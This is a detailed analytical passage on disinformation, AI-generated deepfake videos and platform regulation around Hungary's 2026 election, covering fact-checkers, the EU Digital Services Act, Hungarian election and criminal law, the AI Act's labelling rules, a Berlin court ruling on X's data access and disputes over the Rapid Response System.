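Fact-checkers can also warn voters about disinformation before it appears. In mid-March Lakmusz looked at the run-up to Moldova's 2025 election and listed four things likely to appear in Hungary: fake news under the logos of reliable outlets, fake opinion polls, messages threatening war, and false stories to confuse Hungarians voting from abroad. The fake Euronews report turned up about ten days later. Russian groups borrow logos so often that this was not hard to predict, but Lakmusz had told readers what kind of thing to distrust without telling them to distrust everything.

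Magyar also issued warnings, to a far larger audience. In March he said a Russian smear campaign would start in Bence Tuzson's constituency, and Lakmusz pointed out that strange things had already been going on there. Magyar then suggested that the anonymous pages there were part of the Russian operation. They may have been, but nobody has shown it, and a candidate under attack has an obvious interest in blaming Moscow.

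Krekó and colleagues write that advance warnings "played an important role in neutralizing disinformation before it could spread", especially Russian disinformation. They give no measurement of the effect, which would have required comparing voters who had heard the warnings with similar voters who had not. The Russian stories did stay out of the mainstream Hungarian media, but some were in English and one was in poor Hungarian, so they might have failed without the warnings. Krekó and colleagues also credit Magyar with a kind of fact-checking, because he contested Orbán's claims directly and voters trusted him more than Orbán. That is plausible, and it would make trust in the messenger at least as important as the timing of the message.

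There is even less evidence about training. Idea Foundation's courses for HDMO would have suited older voters, the main audience for the Russian conscription ads, but no results from such training before the election seem to be public.

### Bait

The Matryoshka videos sent to Lakmusz apparently had so few genuine viewers that even a modest article debunking one could have multiplied its audience. EDMO's brief suggests this may have been the aim.

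Ignoring everything that arrives this way is risky too, because a fake sometimes catches on, and by then the correction is late. Lakmusz wrote about the operation and the emails, which at least gave readers information they could use to judge the next video, though it unavoidably gave Matryoshka some attention.

### Who pays for the fact-checking

Fidesz's supporters were criticising Lakmusz before it had done much fact-checking. In February 2022 OJIM (2022), a French site critical of mainstream journalism, published an article about "the Soros networks and methods" behind the project, and the pro-government daily Magyar Nemzet carried it. The article's basic facts about the project are not in dispute. AFP also states that the European Commission co-financed the project from which Lakmusz grew, and that Lakmusz works closely with 444.hu, a news site owned by its publisher, Magyar Jeti. OJIM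 describes 444.hu as left-liberal.

The fact-checkers answer that they disclose their funding, submit to outside review and check both sides. Two assessors for the European Fact-Checking Standards Network found that AFP met the network's standards (EFCSN, 2023), though their assessment covers AFP's work across Europe and not Lakmusz. As for checking both sides, Lakmusz found that Tisza's programme misused price statistics to suggest that some products had become 15 to 24 times more expensive since 2010. In March, it judged Magyar's explanation for high fuel prices only partly true because taxes were not the sole cause. AFP reported in October 2025, in an article that Columbia Gorge News carried, that Magyar had posted an AI-generated photo without a label.

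A sceptic could argue that Lakmusz treated Tisza more gently. In its Hungarian headline about the price statistics, Lakmusz said the national statistics office had misled the people who wrote Tisza's programme. Counting the checks on each party would not show whether Lakmusz was biased, since an impartial fact-checker would correct one side more often if that side made more false claims.

The funding is a more serious problem in this election than in most, because Fidesz was campaigning against the Commission, which helped pay for the fact-checking. When Lakmusz corrected Orbán's account of the loan scheme, it was defending a Commission document while partly funded by the Commission. That is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, which anyone can do here because the sentence about the loan is in the report.

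## EU and Hungarian rules, and who could enforce them

Fact-checkers cannot remove false claims from Facebook. Many Hungarians wanted the execution film taken down after Fidesz's Budapest branch posted it on 18 February, but it was still online a month after the vote. According to the media authority NMHH's *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026), dated 13 May, a significant number of people reported the film to Facebook. Others emailed NMHH, and the chairman of a political party wrote several open letters to its president.

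Several bodies had some connection to the matter, but most had no power over a single video:

| Who | Power over a video on Facebook | What happened with the execution film |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Can remove or label it | Left it up |
| European Commission | Can fine Meta for handling election risks badly, but does not rule on single videos | No known action |
| Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator | Supervises Meta's handling of user reports, alongside the Commission | No known action |
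| NMHH | Can pass formal complaints to Ireland | Published a notice saying it had no jurisdiction |
| National Election Commission | Can find a breach of Hungarian election law | No known decision |
| Hungarian courts | Can rule when a video harms a particular person | The film shows no real person |

### Reporting a false video as illegal

Under Article 16 of the DSA, a platform must let anyone report content they consider illegal, decide on the report carefully, and tell the sender the outcome. Under Article 17, it must give its reasons to any user whose post it restricts.

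The person reporting has to explain why the content is illegal, which is difficult with the execution film. The DSA relies on other EU laws and on national law to define illegal content, and these ban things like threats and child abuse images. A false statement is not illegal merely because it is false, and no general rule stops a party from frightening voters with an invented death. Meta could still have removed the film for breaking Facebook's own rules, but that was Meta's decision.

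There is a good case for not regulating false political claims by law. If platforms had to remove them, someone would have to judge during the campaign whether claims about what Tisza would do in office were true. In Hungary, that person could easily have been an official whom Orbán had recommended for the job.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users a proper way to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disagreed, telling Eunews that it had changed its reporting options and was confident they complied with the law.

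### Articles 34 and 35

The DSA's election rules, Articles 34 and 35, apply only to online platforms and search engines designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess once a year how its service could harm elections and public debate. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, for example by changing its recommendation algorithm or its checks on advertisers. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

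These duties cover a platform's overall systems rather than its handling of individual posts. Meta could therefore comply with both articles while leaving the execution film up, and it could be in breach because of poor systems even if it removed the film.

Quaritsch, in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, finds no working benchmark for how good the systems must be, either in the law or in the Commission's March 2024 election guidelines. In the Romanian, German and Polish elections she examined, platforms called their measures effective, but outside observers kept finding failures. It was unclear whether those failures broke the law, partly because outsiders had so little data.

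Hungary has the same problem, but the evidence there is better. Meta removed the video about the "Mr." and "Mrs." mugs as a prohibited ad, then sold more advertising for the same video for over three weeks. Its enforcement looks ineffective by ordinary standards, but the Commission has not said how often a platform may repeat such a mistake. Quaritsch also thinks platforms' own risk reports pay too little attention to political advertising, and that this neglect may have worsened since Meta and Google stopped selling political ads.

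### What NMHH could do

On 20 February, two days after the film appeared, NMHH (2026) stated in a notice that its president could investigate only companies established in Hungary for breaches of the DSA and had no role in platforms' decisions about illegal content. In a further notice, about the film, NMHH said that it could not supervise Meta's European company because that company is in Ireland, and that it would not give public opinions on matters outside its jurisdiction.

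In its May report, NMHH adds that it had no power to order removals, no authority over AI, and no authority to identify disinformation, even on Hungarian platforms.

NMHH was right that it could not use the DSA to order the film's removal, and a fully independent coordinator could not have done so either. Hungary chose to leave this gap in its national law, since the DSA allows member states to give their authorities the power to order action against illegal content. However, few of the people who wrote to NMHH about the film would have wanted a parliament controlled by Fidesz to give it that power.

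NMHH had one procedure available. Under Article 53, users can complain about a platform to their own country's coordinator, which can pass the complaint to the coordinator where the platform is established. NMHH received emails about the film but says it received no Article 53 complaints. This distinction is legally sound but not very helpful. NMHH published general guides to reporting content, but it does not mention telling the people who had emailed how to make a formal complaint.

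NMHH began preparing for the election in the third quarter of 2025. Between November and February, it met Meta, TikTok, Google, X and Microsoft. In February, it briefed the election authorities, the security services and the highest courts on the DSA. It also arranged for the Czech coordinator to describe its experience of the Czech election the previous autumn.

The Commission, the platforms, the election authorities and the courts held the roundtable in Budapest on 5 March, twelve days into the official campaign. The platforms described their measures and said they met the requirements on algorithmic transparency, and two said they would show users basic information about the election. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the meeting and called it "a purely voluntary initiative", according to Agence Europe's *Hungary organises a round table discussion with several online media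 platforms* (2026).

NMHH's list of participants includes no fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups, even though they had the evidence that the platforms' measures were failing. The day before, fifteen members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to act on suspected disinformation and interference on Facebook and Instagram. Agence Europe's report on their question, *Fifteen MEPs call on European Commission*, refers to dozens of cases of sponsored disinformation that Lakmusz had found.

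NMHH also tested its channels for alerting platforms to urgent problems, checking response times and looking for technical faults, and found no disruptions. The tests were more informative than a description of the channels would have been, but NMHH had agreed them with the platforms beforehand, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a platform would respond to an unexpected alert.

### An empty inbox

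From two weeks before the vote until the end of the week after it, NMHH staff watched for incident reports outside office hours but received none. NMHH's president received no indication from users or other authorities of any incident or systemic risk to the election.

That is weak evidence about what was happening online. A footnote in NMHH's own report links to articles about a pro-Fidesz troll farm, AI videos on TikTok and the alleged Russian plans. NMHH told people throughout the campaign that it could not act on content, and it suggests that this clear message may be why people took their objections to the election committees. Researchers and fact-checkers used a voluntary reporting channel to the platforms, which does not include national coordinators. NMHH had no authority to search for disinformation or foreign interference on its own initiative, so it depended on reports that hardly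 anyone had a reason to send.

The report's best evidence of covert activity comes from TikTok, which publishes monthly figures on the networks of fake accounts it removes:

| Removed | Accounts | Followers | Run from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | 95 | 131,342 | Hungary | Promote Fidesz |
| Dec 2025 | 28 | 18,247 | Hungary | Promote Fidesz |
| Feb 2026 | 107 | 37,070 | Hungary | Criticise Tisza, using AI-generated content |
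| Feb 2026 | 45 | 47,114 | Ukraine | Discredit European politicians, including Orbán |
| Mar 2026 | 91 | 246 | Hungary | Criticise Tisza |
| Mar 2026 | 62 | 1,452 | Hungary | Criticise Fidesz |

The four networks that helped Fidesz had about 187,000 followers, and the two that opposed it had about 49,000. These totals probably count some people more than once, because users could follow several accounts. Five of the six networks operated from Hungary, which fits Teczár's estimate that most of the disinformation was domestic. TikTok reported no Russian network, but it could report only networks it had detected. An operation run from Ukraine does not necessarily involve the Ukrainian state.

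The other large platforms had published no comparable figures for the campaign when NMHH finished its report. NMHH concludes that the law should specify which authority deals with disinformation and foreign interference, and what information the authorities may share with one another.

### The sole trusted flagger

Under the DSA, platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", though they can still reject those reports. A national coordinator appoints these organisations for their expertise. Hungary had only one, the Internet Hotline. Lakmusz's *The Hungarian Media Authority favoured its own ranks* (2026) found that NMHH runs the hotline from its own headquarters.

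NMHH appointed the hotline as a trusted flagger in October 2024. It told Lakmusz that the two roles were separate because the president acts as coordinator, while an office that the president cannot instruct on professional matters runs the hotline. But the president appoints and can dismiss that office's head. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union said NMHH had broken no explicit rule of the DSA, but he saw a conflict of interest because a coordinator checks a flagger's annual report and can revoke its status. Lakmusz found no similar arrangement in any other member state, and the Irish coordinator's handbook rules it out.

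The arrangement probably made little difference to the AI videos. The hotline mostly dealt with phishing and material published without someone's consent, and even an independent flagger would have had to show that the execution film was illegal. Hungary lacked a second flagger that was independent of the state and had some knowledge of election law. It could have used its priority to report the few election posts that were plainly illegal.

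### Election law and the criminal code

The National Election Commission (NEC) could do more than NMHH because it rules on breaches of election law. The Curia, Hungary's supreme court, reviews its decisions within days. NMHH highlights NEC decisions on mayors who used their official pages to take sides and on posts that gave misleading information about when or how to vote. The NEC also considered complaints that negative claims were false, but none led to a final decision that a claim was false.

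It is unclear whether the NEC could have had anything removed from Facebook. Hungary's rules on political advertising cover broadcasters and the press, and social media platforms are legally neither. NMHH suggests examining whether the NEC may order a platform to take down content that breaks election law. Until that is settled, the video could stay online even if a complainant won the case.

The criminal code is more relevant to the deepfake in which Magyar appears to announce pension cuts. Since 2013, making a false or doctored recording to damage someone's reputation has been an offence in Hungary, punishable by up to one year in prison. Publishing such a recording carries up to two years, or three if it reaches a wide audience. A Fidesz-led parliament created these offences after a news site published a staged video of supposed vote-buying in the town of Baja.

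The pension video appears to fit the offence quite well. Balázs Orbán's lawyers could argue that he meant to expose Tisza's policy, not to damage Magyar's reputation, and a court would have to decide whether the video was meant to make Magyar look dishonest or just to make him unpopular. Enforcement was far too slow. Magyar complained more than five months before the vote, and no court is known to have ruled on the question by election day.

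### Court rulings on Tisza's supposed programme

Courts moved faster against news outlets. Hungarian law lets anyone who is the subject of a false claim in the press demand a correction, and sue if the outlet refuses. Tisza won several cases this way.

In November 2025 a court ruled against the outlets Index, Magyar Nemzet and Ripost over a memorandum dated 17 July that they had presented as an internal Tisza document about taxes. XpatLoop's *Index Lied* (2025) gives Magyar's account of the ruling, so the wording may be his.

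Another case concerned the 600-page programme. The court of first instance partly upheld Tisza's claim and ordered Index to publish a correction, though a much shorter one than Tisza had wanted. Magyar said the court had found that AI had invented some of the references cited in the article, according to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*. Index said it would appeal, but the final ruling also went against it. Daily News Hungary reports that Index then admitted that the document had no connection with Tisza and that every claim drawn from it was unfounded. (It dates the Index article to November and Szelényi dates the programme to September, perhaps because several supposed Tisza documents were in circulation.)

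The pro-government tabloid Bors prepared a special edition about Tisza's alleged austerity plans, intended for more than four million households. The Budapest Metropolitan Court issued an interim injunction against distributing it in print or online, but Bors announced that it would distribute it anyway, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian tabloid defies court ruling over Tisza Party misinformation*. Lakmusz confirms that the paper went to every household despite a court ruling.

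These rulings helped fact-checkers and Magyar, who could say that a court had found the claims false. But a press correction binds only the outlet that was sued. The rulings did not oblige Fidesz politicians to delete their videos about the same programme or the government to withdraw its questionnaires. Tisza would have had to bring a separate case against each, under slower procedures.

### The platforms' own AI rules

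For most AI videos, then, the platforms' own rules mattered most. Meta, YouTube and TikTok all require users to disclose realistic AI-generated content, but they differ in what they do next.

Meta's policy, which it rewrote in 2024, relies on labels. Users must disclose realistic video or audio made or altered with AI, and Meta can add a more prominent label if the content has a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Meta now removes a manipulated video only if it breaks another rule, such as one on voter interference or violence.

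YouTube also relies mainly on disclosure, with a more visible label for sensitive subjects such as elections. People who find a realistic AI version of themselves can ask YouTube to remove it under the platform's privacy rules. The company weighs these requests against the public interest, and a politician is likely to have a weaker claim than a private person.

TikTok is the strictest. It prohibits some AI content even when it is labelled, including fake reports from authoritative sources and videos that falsely show public figures endorsing something or being victims of bullying. The straitjacket video would arguably have broken that rule.

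Most of the catalogued videos appeared on Facebook, which has the weakest policy on removal. Meta's labelling was also unreliable, since Voltsichina and colleagues found that the company applied its manipulated-media policy inconsistently to unlabelled AI videos. None of the three companies requires a label on an obvious cartoon. That is sensible, but it means that the NEM video with the fox, which was played 28 million times, needed no AI disclosure on any of their platforms.

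### The AI Act came too late

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. It also requires people or organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made them. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, almost four months after the April vote.

The EU amended the Act just before that date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not change when the transparency duties began. The one concession was that AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. That deadline has now passed. Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need a label, according to Reed Smith's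 *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and has published the final code of practice on marking and labelling. The code is voluntary, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but the duties it helps companies meet are mandatory.

If Article 50 had applied during the campaign, Balázs Orbán would have had to label the pension video. NEM would probably have had to label its copy of the telephone video as well, although the Act allows lighter disclosure for work that is evidently fictional or satirical. It is less clear whether the execution film would have needed a label. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic depictions of existing places and events as well as people, but only if viewers would wrongly take them for authentic, and Fidesz could have argued that nobody mistook the film for real footage.

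Article 50 would not have covered the shortened conscription quotation, because the footage was real. Where the duty does apply, the penalty is for hiding the use of AI, not for lying, so a labelled deepfake of Magyar announcing pension cuts would comply. Because national authorities supervise the people who publish deepfakes, a future government could again have its own appointees judging its own party's videos.

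### The Berlin case over X's data

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, very large platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data on their services to study risks such as election interference. This right led to the clearest legal victory connected with the Hungarian election, in a Berlin court.

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, applied to X for data on 5 November 2025 to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference on the platform. X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later. The regional court decided that the case did not belong in Germany, but DRI appealed. On 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) ordered X to provide access until 30 June to past and real-time data, including likes, reposts, replies, the text of posts and public information about users.

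X's European company is in Ireland, so the main question was whether a German court could hear the case. EU rules let a claimant sue where the harm occurs if the claim resembles one for a wrongful act. The court reasoned that X prevented DRI from detecting risks by withholding the data, and that this harm occurred in Berlin, where DRI did its research. Researchers therefore had an alternative to suing in Ireland, where litigation is expensive.

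X also argued that DRI was an activist organisation, not a researcher. The court answered that the DSA allows civil society organisations to do research and that political aims do not disqualify them. It accepted that the matter was urgent because an ordinary lawsuit would have ended long after the election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that DRI had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. This time it gave X strict deadlines.

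Critics saw the lawsuit itself as interference. The European Conservative's *EU-Backed NGO Sues X For Refusing To Grant Access* reports that MCC Brussels, a think tank close to Orbán's government, called it a "foreign power grab", and notes that DRI receives money from the EU and the German government. It is fair to point out the funding, but DRI was asking to read public posts, and the order gave it no say over which of them stayed up. The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* quotes the reply of Elon Musk, whose company owns X, "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want," although DRI had asked for access to posts, not the algorithm.

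X could not appeal, and *Data access under the DSA*, by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, calls the judgment final. It is not publicly known whether X delivered usable data before 12 April. Quaritsch wrote before the vote that X was still rejecting researchers' requests despite losing in court and being fined €40 million by the Commission. That sum appears to be the data-access part of the €120 million fine that Alvarado Rincón and colleagues mention. The Commission had found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests.

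DRI had also won access to X, one of the less important platforms in Hungary, with about 790,000 monthly users against Facebook's 7.1 million. The data would have helped researchers study the fake Euronews report and other Russian stories, which spread mainly on X, but not NEM's videos. On Facebook, researchers still had to work with what Meta chose to publish in its Ad Library.

### What the Commission did

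The Commission had the strongest powers over Facebook, and it spoke forcefully during the campaign. On 7 April, US vice-president JD Vance visited Hungary to support Orbán and accused Brussels of interfering in the election. Regnier replied for the Commission, "Who is manipulating algorithms? Again, online platforms," as quoted in Kyiv Independent's *European Commission uses JD Vance attack to bring attention to social media*. The Commission had the authority to investigate platforms if it believed they were manipulating the election.

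The Commission had already opened three related cases before the Hungarian campaign. Quaritsch lists formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram over deceptive ads, disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts, against TikTok over its recommendation system and political content, and against X over information manipulation. The Commission had not reached a decision on elections in any of them when Quaritsch wrote, and she warned that fear of an American backlash might slow it down.

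Slow enforcement can leave coordinated accounts free to move on to another election. Researchers identified a small network of such accounts on X before a Dutch election. The Dutch regulator left the matter to the Commission, which confirmed that it was investigating whether X had done enough to protect European elections. According to Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026), the same accounts turned to Hungary in late March and April, amplifying pro-Russian and pro-Orbán posts in the same way as before.

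After the vote, the Commission promised faster enforcement. In June, a senior official said it planned DSA enforcement actions every month and had so far issued 13 preliminary findings against large platforms (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026, *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*). By early December 2026, however, the Commission had announced no proceedings specifically about the Hungarian election, and there is no public record that it had sent a platform a formal request about the election or answered the fifteen MEPs.

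The Commission could still reach a decision later in its case against Facebook and Instagram. It opened the case in April 2024, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing it. Evidence from Hungary would be relevant. Liberties sent the Commission its brief on the official campaign on 16 April, four days after the election.

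## The Rapid Response System: reports, removals and the charge of censorship

Hungarian fact-checkers and researchers reported individual posts, accounts and ads through a voluntary channel, the Rapid Response System, while the Commission's formal cases against the platforms remained undecided. Fidesz and its American allies called the system a way of censoring Orbán.

The system comes from the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of commitments for platforms, advertising bodies, fact-checkers and civil society groups. The Code has 44 signatories and now forms part of the DSA's framework, according to the Irish news site Gript. Measure 37.2 of the Code was a commitment to set up a fast reporting channel for special situations such as elections. The signatories first tried it at the 2024 European elections.

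### From a report to a decision

The signatories explain the procedure on a question-and-answer page, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections*:

1. A fact-checker or civil society group that has signed the Code, or EDMO's hub for the country, finds a post, an account or a trend that it considers an urgent threat to the election. Parties, authorities and ordinary users have no access to the channel.
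2. The group reports it through the form that any user can fill in, then sends it to the platform through the system, where the two sides can discuss it.
3. The platform compares the content with its own rules and decides what to do, if anything. It has not promised any particular response.
4. The channel closes a week after the vote, which in Hungary meant 19 April.

Political Capital and Lakmusz submitted the Hungarian reports as members of HDMO. For a report to succeed, they had to show that the content broke a platform's rules, and a false claim did not necessarily do so. Meta had banned political ads, so a paid video about an invented Tisza tax was a good candidate for removal, but the same video shared as an ordinary post was not.

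EDMO Ireland, which used the system in Ireland's 2025 presidential election, lists the participating platforms as Facebook and Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn. X is not among them. It left the Code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. The fake Euronews report and the Matryoshka videos spread mainly on X, so they were largely beyond the system's reach.

### Who opened it, and when

The system opened for Hungary on Monday, 16 March. Commission spokesman Regnier told that day's press briefing that the signatories had "decided on Friday to activate this mechanism today", according to ANSA's *EU activates system to combat online disinformation ahead of Hungarian elections*. NMHH gives the same date. Some articles give later dates, which seem to be those of later announcements. The European Conservative's *Brussels Moves To Police Hungary Vote* says the Commission confirmed the step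 on Tuesday. Brussels Signal's *Who is behind DSA’s hunt for so-called ‘disinformation’ on Hungary?* says the Commission announced on 18 March that it would activate the system.

By 16 March, every video in Political Capital's catalogue had been online for more than three weeks, and NEM's fox cartoon had been online for five months. The channel could still deal with copies and new ads, but it opened too late to stop any of the best-known AI videos from reaching their first viewers.

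Regnier's account doesn't quite match the signatories' page, where they say the system opens automatically four weeks before voting day. That would have been Sunday, 15 March, so Friday's decision may have been little more than an agreement to start on the Monday. For Bulgaria's election on 19 April, the Commission said Bulgaria had asked for the system, according to BTA's *European Commission Confirms Bulgaria Has Activated Rapid Response System Ahead of Elections*. Whoever formally starts the system, the signatories say they open it for every national election in the EU, so Hungary was not singled out.

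Accounts of the Commission's role differ more. The signatories say the Commission provides only logistical support and cannot report content. EDMO Ireland says the Commission facilitates the process as chair of the Code's task force, while NMHH says the cooperation doesn't involve the Commission. Voltsichina and colleagues, whose organisations used the system, write that the Commission "activates and coordinates" it. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) describes the strongest role, stating that the system lets Brussels "require major online platforms to act swiftly".

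The Commission chairs the task force and announced the opening at its own briefing, so NMHH goes too far in leaving the Commission out. But Brussels Signal cites no rule that would let the Commission order a removal through the system, and the signatories describe a system that doesn't allow this. The Commission's real influence over the platforms comes from being the only body that can fine them under the DSA's election rules, as every company in the system knows.

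### What the platforms did

Voltsichina and colleagues published the results in September 2026. The figures are the reporting organisations' own counts.

| Platform | Reported by | What they reported | Removed | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Political Capital | 1,739 items | 73% (61% of the ads) | Usually replied within a day |
| Meta | Lakmusz | 86 links | 77% | Left one page of unlabelled AI videos untouched |
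| Google | Political Capital | 15 ads | None | No written reply |
| TikTok | Political Capital | 105 accounts | None | Found no current violations |

Political Capital reported 1,739 items to Meta, about ten times the 177 that EDMO Ireland reported to all platforms combined during the Irish election. Meta removed about 1,270 of Political Capital's items (73%) and left roughly 470 up. It removed ads less often than other items, which is a little surprising because a paid political ad broke one of Meta's own simple rules, while identifying a fake account takes some investigation.

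Meta answered reports within one to two hours on election day, a Sunday, but Political Capital recorded no activity from the company on other weekends. On one of those weekends, on Sunday 5 April, the page Kutyakalandok launched ten ads at once. Nobody knows whether its operators chose the day because of Meta's apparent weekend inactivity.

Google's performance is harder to excuse than Meta's. Political Capital emailed Google about the 15 ads for the government's "National Petition", and Meta had removed nearly identical ones after similar reports. Google had its own ban on political ads, so it could hardly have considered the subject outside its responsibility. It may have judged that these ads were not political, but it never said so. Voltsichina and colleagues consider Google's silence a likely breach of the DSA, including the duty to handle reports of illegal content. That duty may not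 apply, because an ad can break Google's rules without breaking any law.

TikTok did at least answer Political Capital's reports about the 105 accounts. Its reporting page showed the cases as closed very soon after Political Capital filed them, but TikTok then examined them further. It said it had detected no current violations, without saying what it had checked. When Democracy Reporting International used the same system to report networks totalling 606 TikTok accounts in Germany, Romania and Poland, many of them posing as politicians or parties, TikTok removed 414.

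### Two pages that Meta could have labelled

Lakmusz reported three Facebook pages that had published AI videos of political figures without adequate labels. Its reports cited Meta's manipulated-media policy, which relies on labels, but Meta labelled none of the videos. It removed two of the pages and did nothing about the third.

Meta may have had another reason, such as the use of fake accounts by the people running the two pages, but Voltsichina and colleagues mention none. On the published facts, Meta went further than its own policy or the reports required. Removing a page also deletes any harmless posts on it. For anyone worried about excessive removal, this is a better example than most of Fidesz's complaints, though there is no sign that the Commission was involved.

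Meta left the third page untouched, so the company probably had not adopted a stricter policy for the election. Its reviewers seem to have handled three similar reports in two different ways.

### What a removal rate leaves out

The 73% removal rate is the share of reported items that Meta removed. Nobody knows how much prohibited content went unreported, so the published figures don't show how much of the total was removed because of the reports. It could be close to three quarters if Political Capital found nearly all the prohibited content, or about 7% if it found a tenth.

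The rate also depends on what the monitors chose to report. A mediocre platform can score higher than a good one if its monitors report only obvious violations while the good platform's monitors report everything suspicious. Relaunched ads distort the count further. If Meta removes ten identical ads from a page after a report, they could count as ten successes, even if the operators have the same video running again the next morning.

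The rate also doesn't show how many people saw the content before it was removed. An average response of under a day was quick by the standards of the previous autumn, but slow for an ad that might run for only one to three days. Response time was also measured from when Political Capital sent its report, so removing an ad that had already run for a week could count as fast.

Some of the removals might have happened without the Rapid Response System. Users could report the same posts, Meta's own software also scanned for political ads, and the monitors had to use the ordinary form as well as the special channel. Measuring what the system added would require comparing items the monitors reported through it with similar items they did not. Monitors who found deceptive videos days before an election would understandably not want to leave half of them unreported.

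Finally, a high rate can be good or bad for free speech. Political advertising is legal in the EU, so Meta removed lawful speech whenever it took down an ad only for being political. The advertiser could still post the same video without paying, and the rule applied to every party. But not all these removals count as successes if the aim is to leave lawful speech alone. Nobody has published the number of reported posts that Meta removed by mistake or later restored.

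### The "Facebook blockade"

On 18 March Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, told Hungarian journalists, "After the oil blockade, here's the Facebook blockade." According to a report from the state news agency MTI, carried in XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026), he said the Commission had left it to supposedly civil organisations that favoured Magyar to restrict content. He named Political Capital, Amnesty and Magyar Jeti, the publisher of Lakmusz. He said that the Hungarian consortium had received more than a billion forints (about €2.5 million) from Brussels in recent years, and that platforms had to demote what these groups reported or face fines of up to 6% of their revenue. Fidesz's MEPs also announced a petition asking the Commission to disclose which groups took part and which content they had affected.

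Vice-President Vance took up the charge in Budapest on 7 April, calling the EU's conduct in Hungary "one of the worst examples of election interference" he had ever seen, according to EDMO's *Weekly Pulse 3* (2026). Neither EDMO nor the Kyiv Independent's *US lawmakers allege European Commission interference, censorship ahead of Hungary election* (2026) reports him naming a post that Brussels had suppressed.

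On 9 April two Republican members of Congress, Chris Smith and Andy Harris, wrote to Ursula von der Leyen (Office of Chris Smith, 2026). They argued that the DSA's risk categories are so broad, and the incentives to comply so strong, that platforms will restrict lawful opinions without being ordered to, which they called "indirect censorship". They also wrote that Hungarian officials and commentators had "demonstrated" discrimination against pro-government views, but gave no example. The next day Smith and Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote in a second letter that, according to "public reporting", the Commission "may be engaged in similar activities" in Hungary to those they alleged in earlier elections.

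The evidence about earlier elections comes from a staff report that Jordan's committee had released in February, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). The report describes company documents that the committee obtained by subpoena and more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020. It concludes that the Commission successfully pressed platforms to change the moderation rules they apply worldwide. The pro-Orbán think tank MCC Brussels quotes documents in which companies felt they "didn't really have a choice" about cooperating with the Commission. The Code's officially voluntary status makes little difference to a company that believes this.

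The full charge is stronger than Dömötör's slogan. The Commission funds some of the organisations that report content. It also decides whether to fine the companies that receive the reports, and it had an open case against Meta that covered disinformation. It would therefore never need to order a removal, because Meta could decide for itself that agreeing with the monitors was safer than arguing with them. The public would not see which posts Meta had removed as a result.

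### The replies from Brussels

The Commission mainly answered that the system is voluntary. Regnier told reporters that it lets fact-checkers and civil groups "quickly flag potential interference". Replying to Vance, he accused the platforms themselves of silencing political voices and defended the DSA as a law backed by the member states and a large majority in the European Parliament, Kyiv Independent reports. The Commission had already called the House committee's allegations "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, 2026). On 29 April, Fidesz MEPs repeated their charge in a parliamentary debate in Strasbourg, and Commissioner Michael McGrath denied any interference (Magyar Nemzet, *Fidesz MEPs Accuse European Commission of Interfering in Hungary's Elections*, 2026).

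EDMO answered that platforms always make the decisions under their own rules and bear sole responsibility for them. It warned against treating the two sides as equivalent, because pro-Orbán forces had produced "the vast majority" of the disinformation and manipulation before the vote. EDMO is an interested party, since its Hungarian hub sent in the reports.

Dömötör was wrong about the obligation to act on reports. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaking its rules, but refusing a report from Lakmusz doesn't by itself break them. The European Conservative's *Brussels' Rapid Response System* (2026) makes a related mistake when it says the system lets these groups act as "trusted flaggers". Trusted flagger is a separate legal status under the DSA, and in Hungary only NMHH's own hotline held it.

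The results also count against the idea that platforms felt they had to obey. Google ignored all 15 reports, TikTok rejected the one about the 105 accounts, and Meta left more than a quarter of Political Capital's items online. Fidesz's execution film also stayed up. It isn't known whether anyone reported it through the system, but a campaign to silence Orbán's party would probably have taken it down.

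This doesn't refute the argument about indirect pressure, because the fear of a fine could have influenced Meta without influencing Google. "Pure nonsense" is also a weak answer to subpoenaed documents. Someone who felt they had no choice about joining a code of conduct is describing real pressure, even if the committee that published the remark has its own political aims. But the documents came out in February and concern earlier events, so they cannot show what happened to a Hungarian post in March. A simpler explanation for the ads than fear of Brussels is that Meta had banned political advertising because it disliked an EU law, and the monitors were asking it to apply its own ban.

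### The posts that Fidesz said had disappeared

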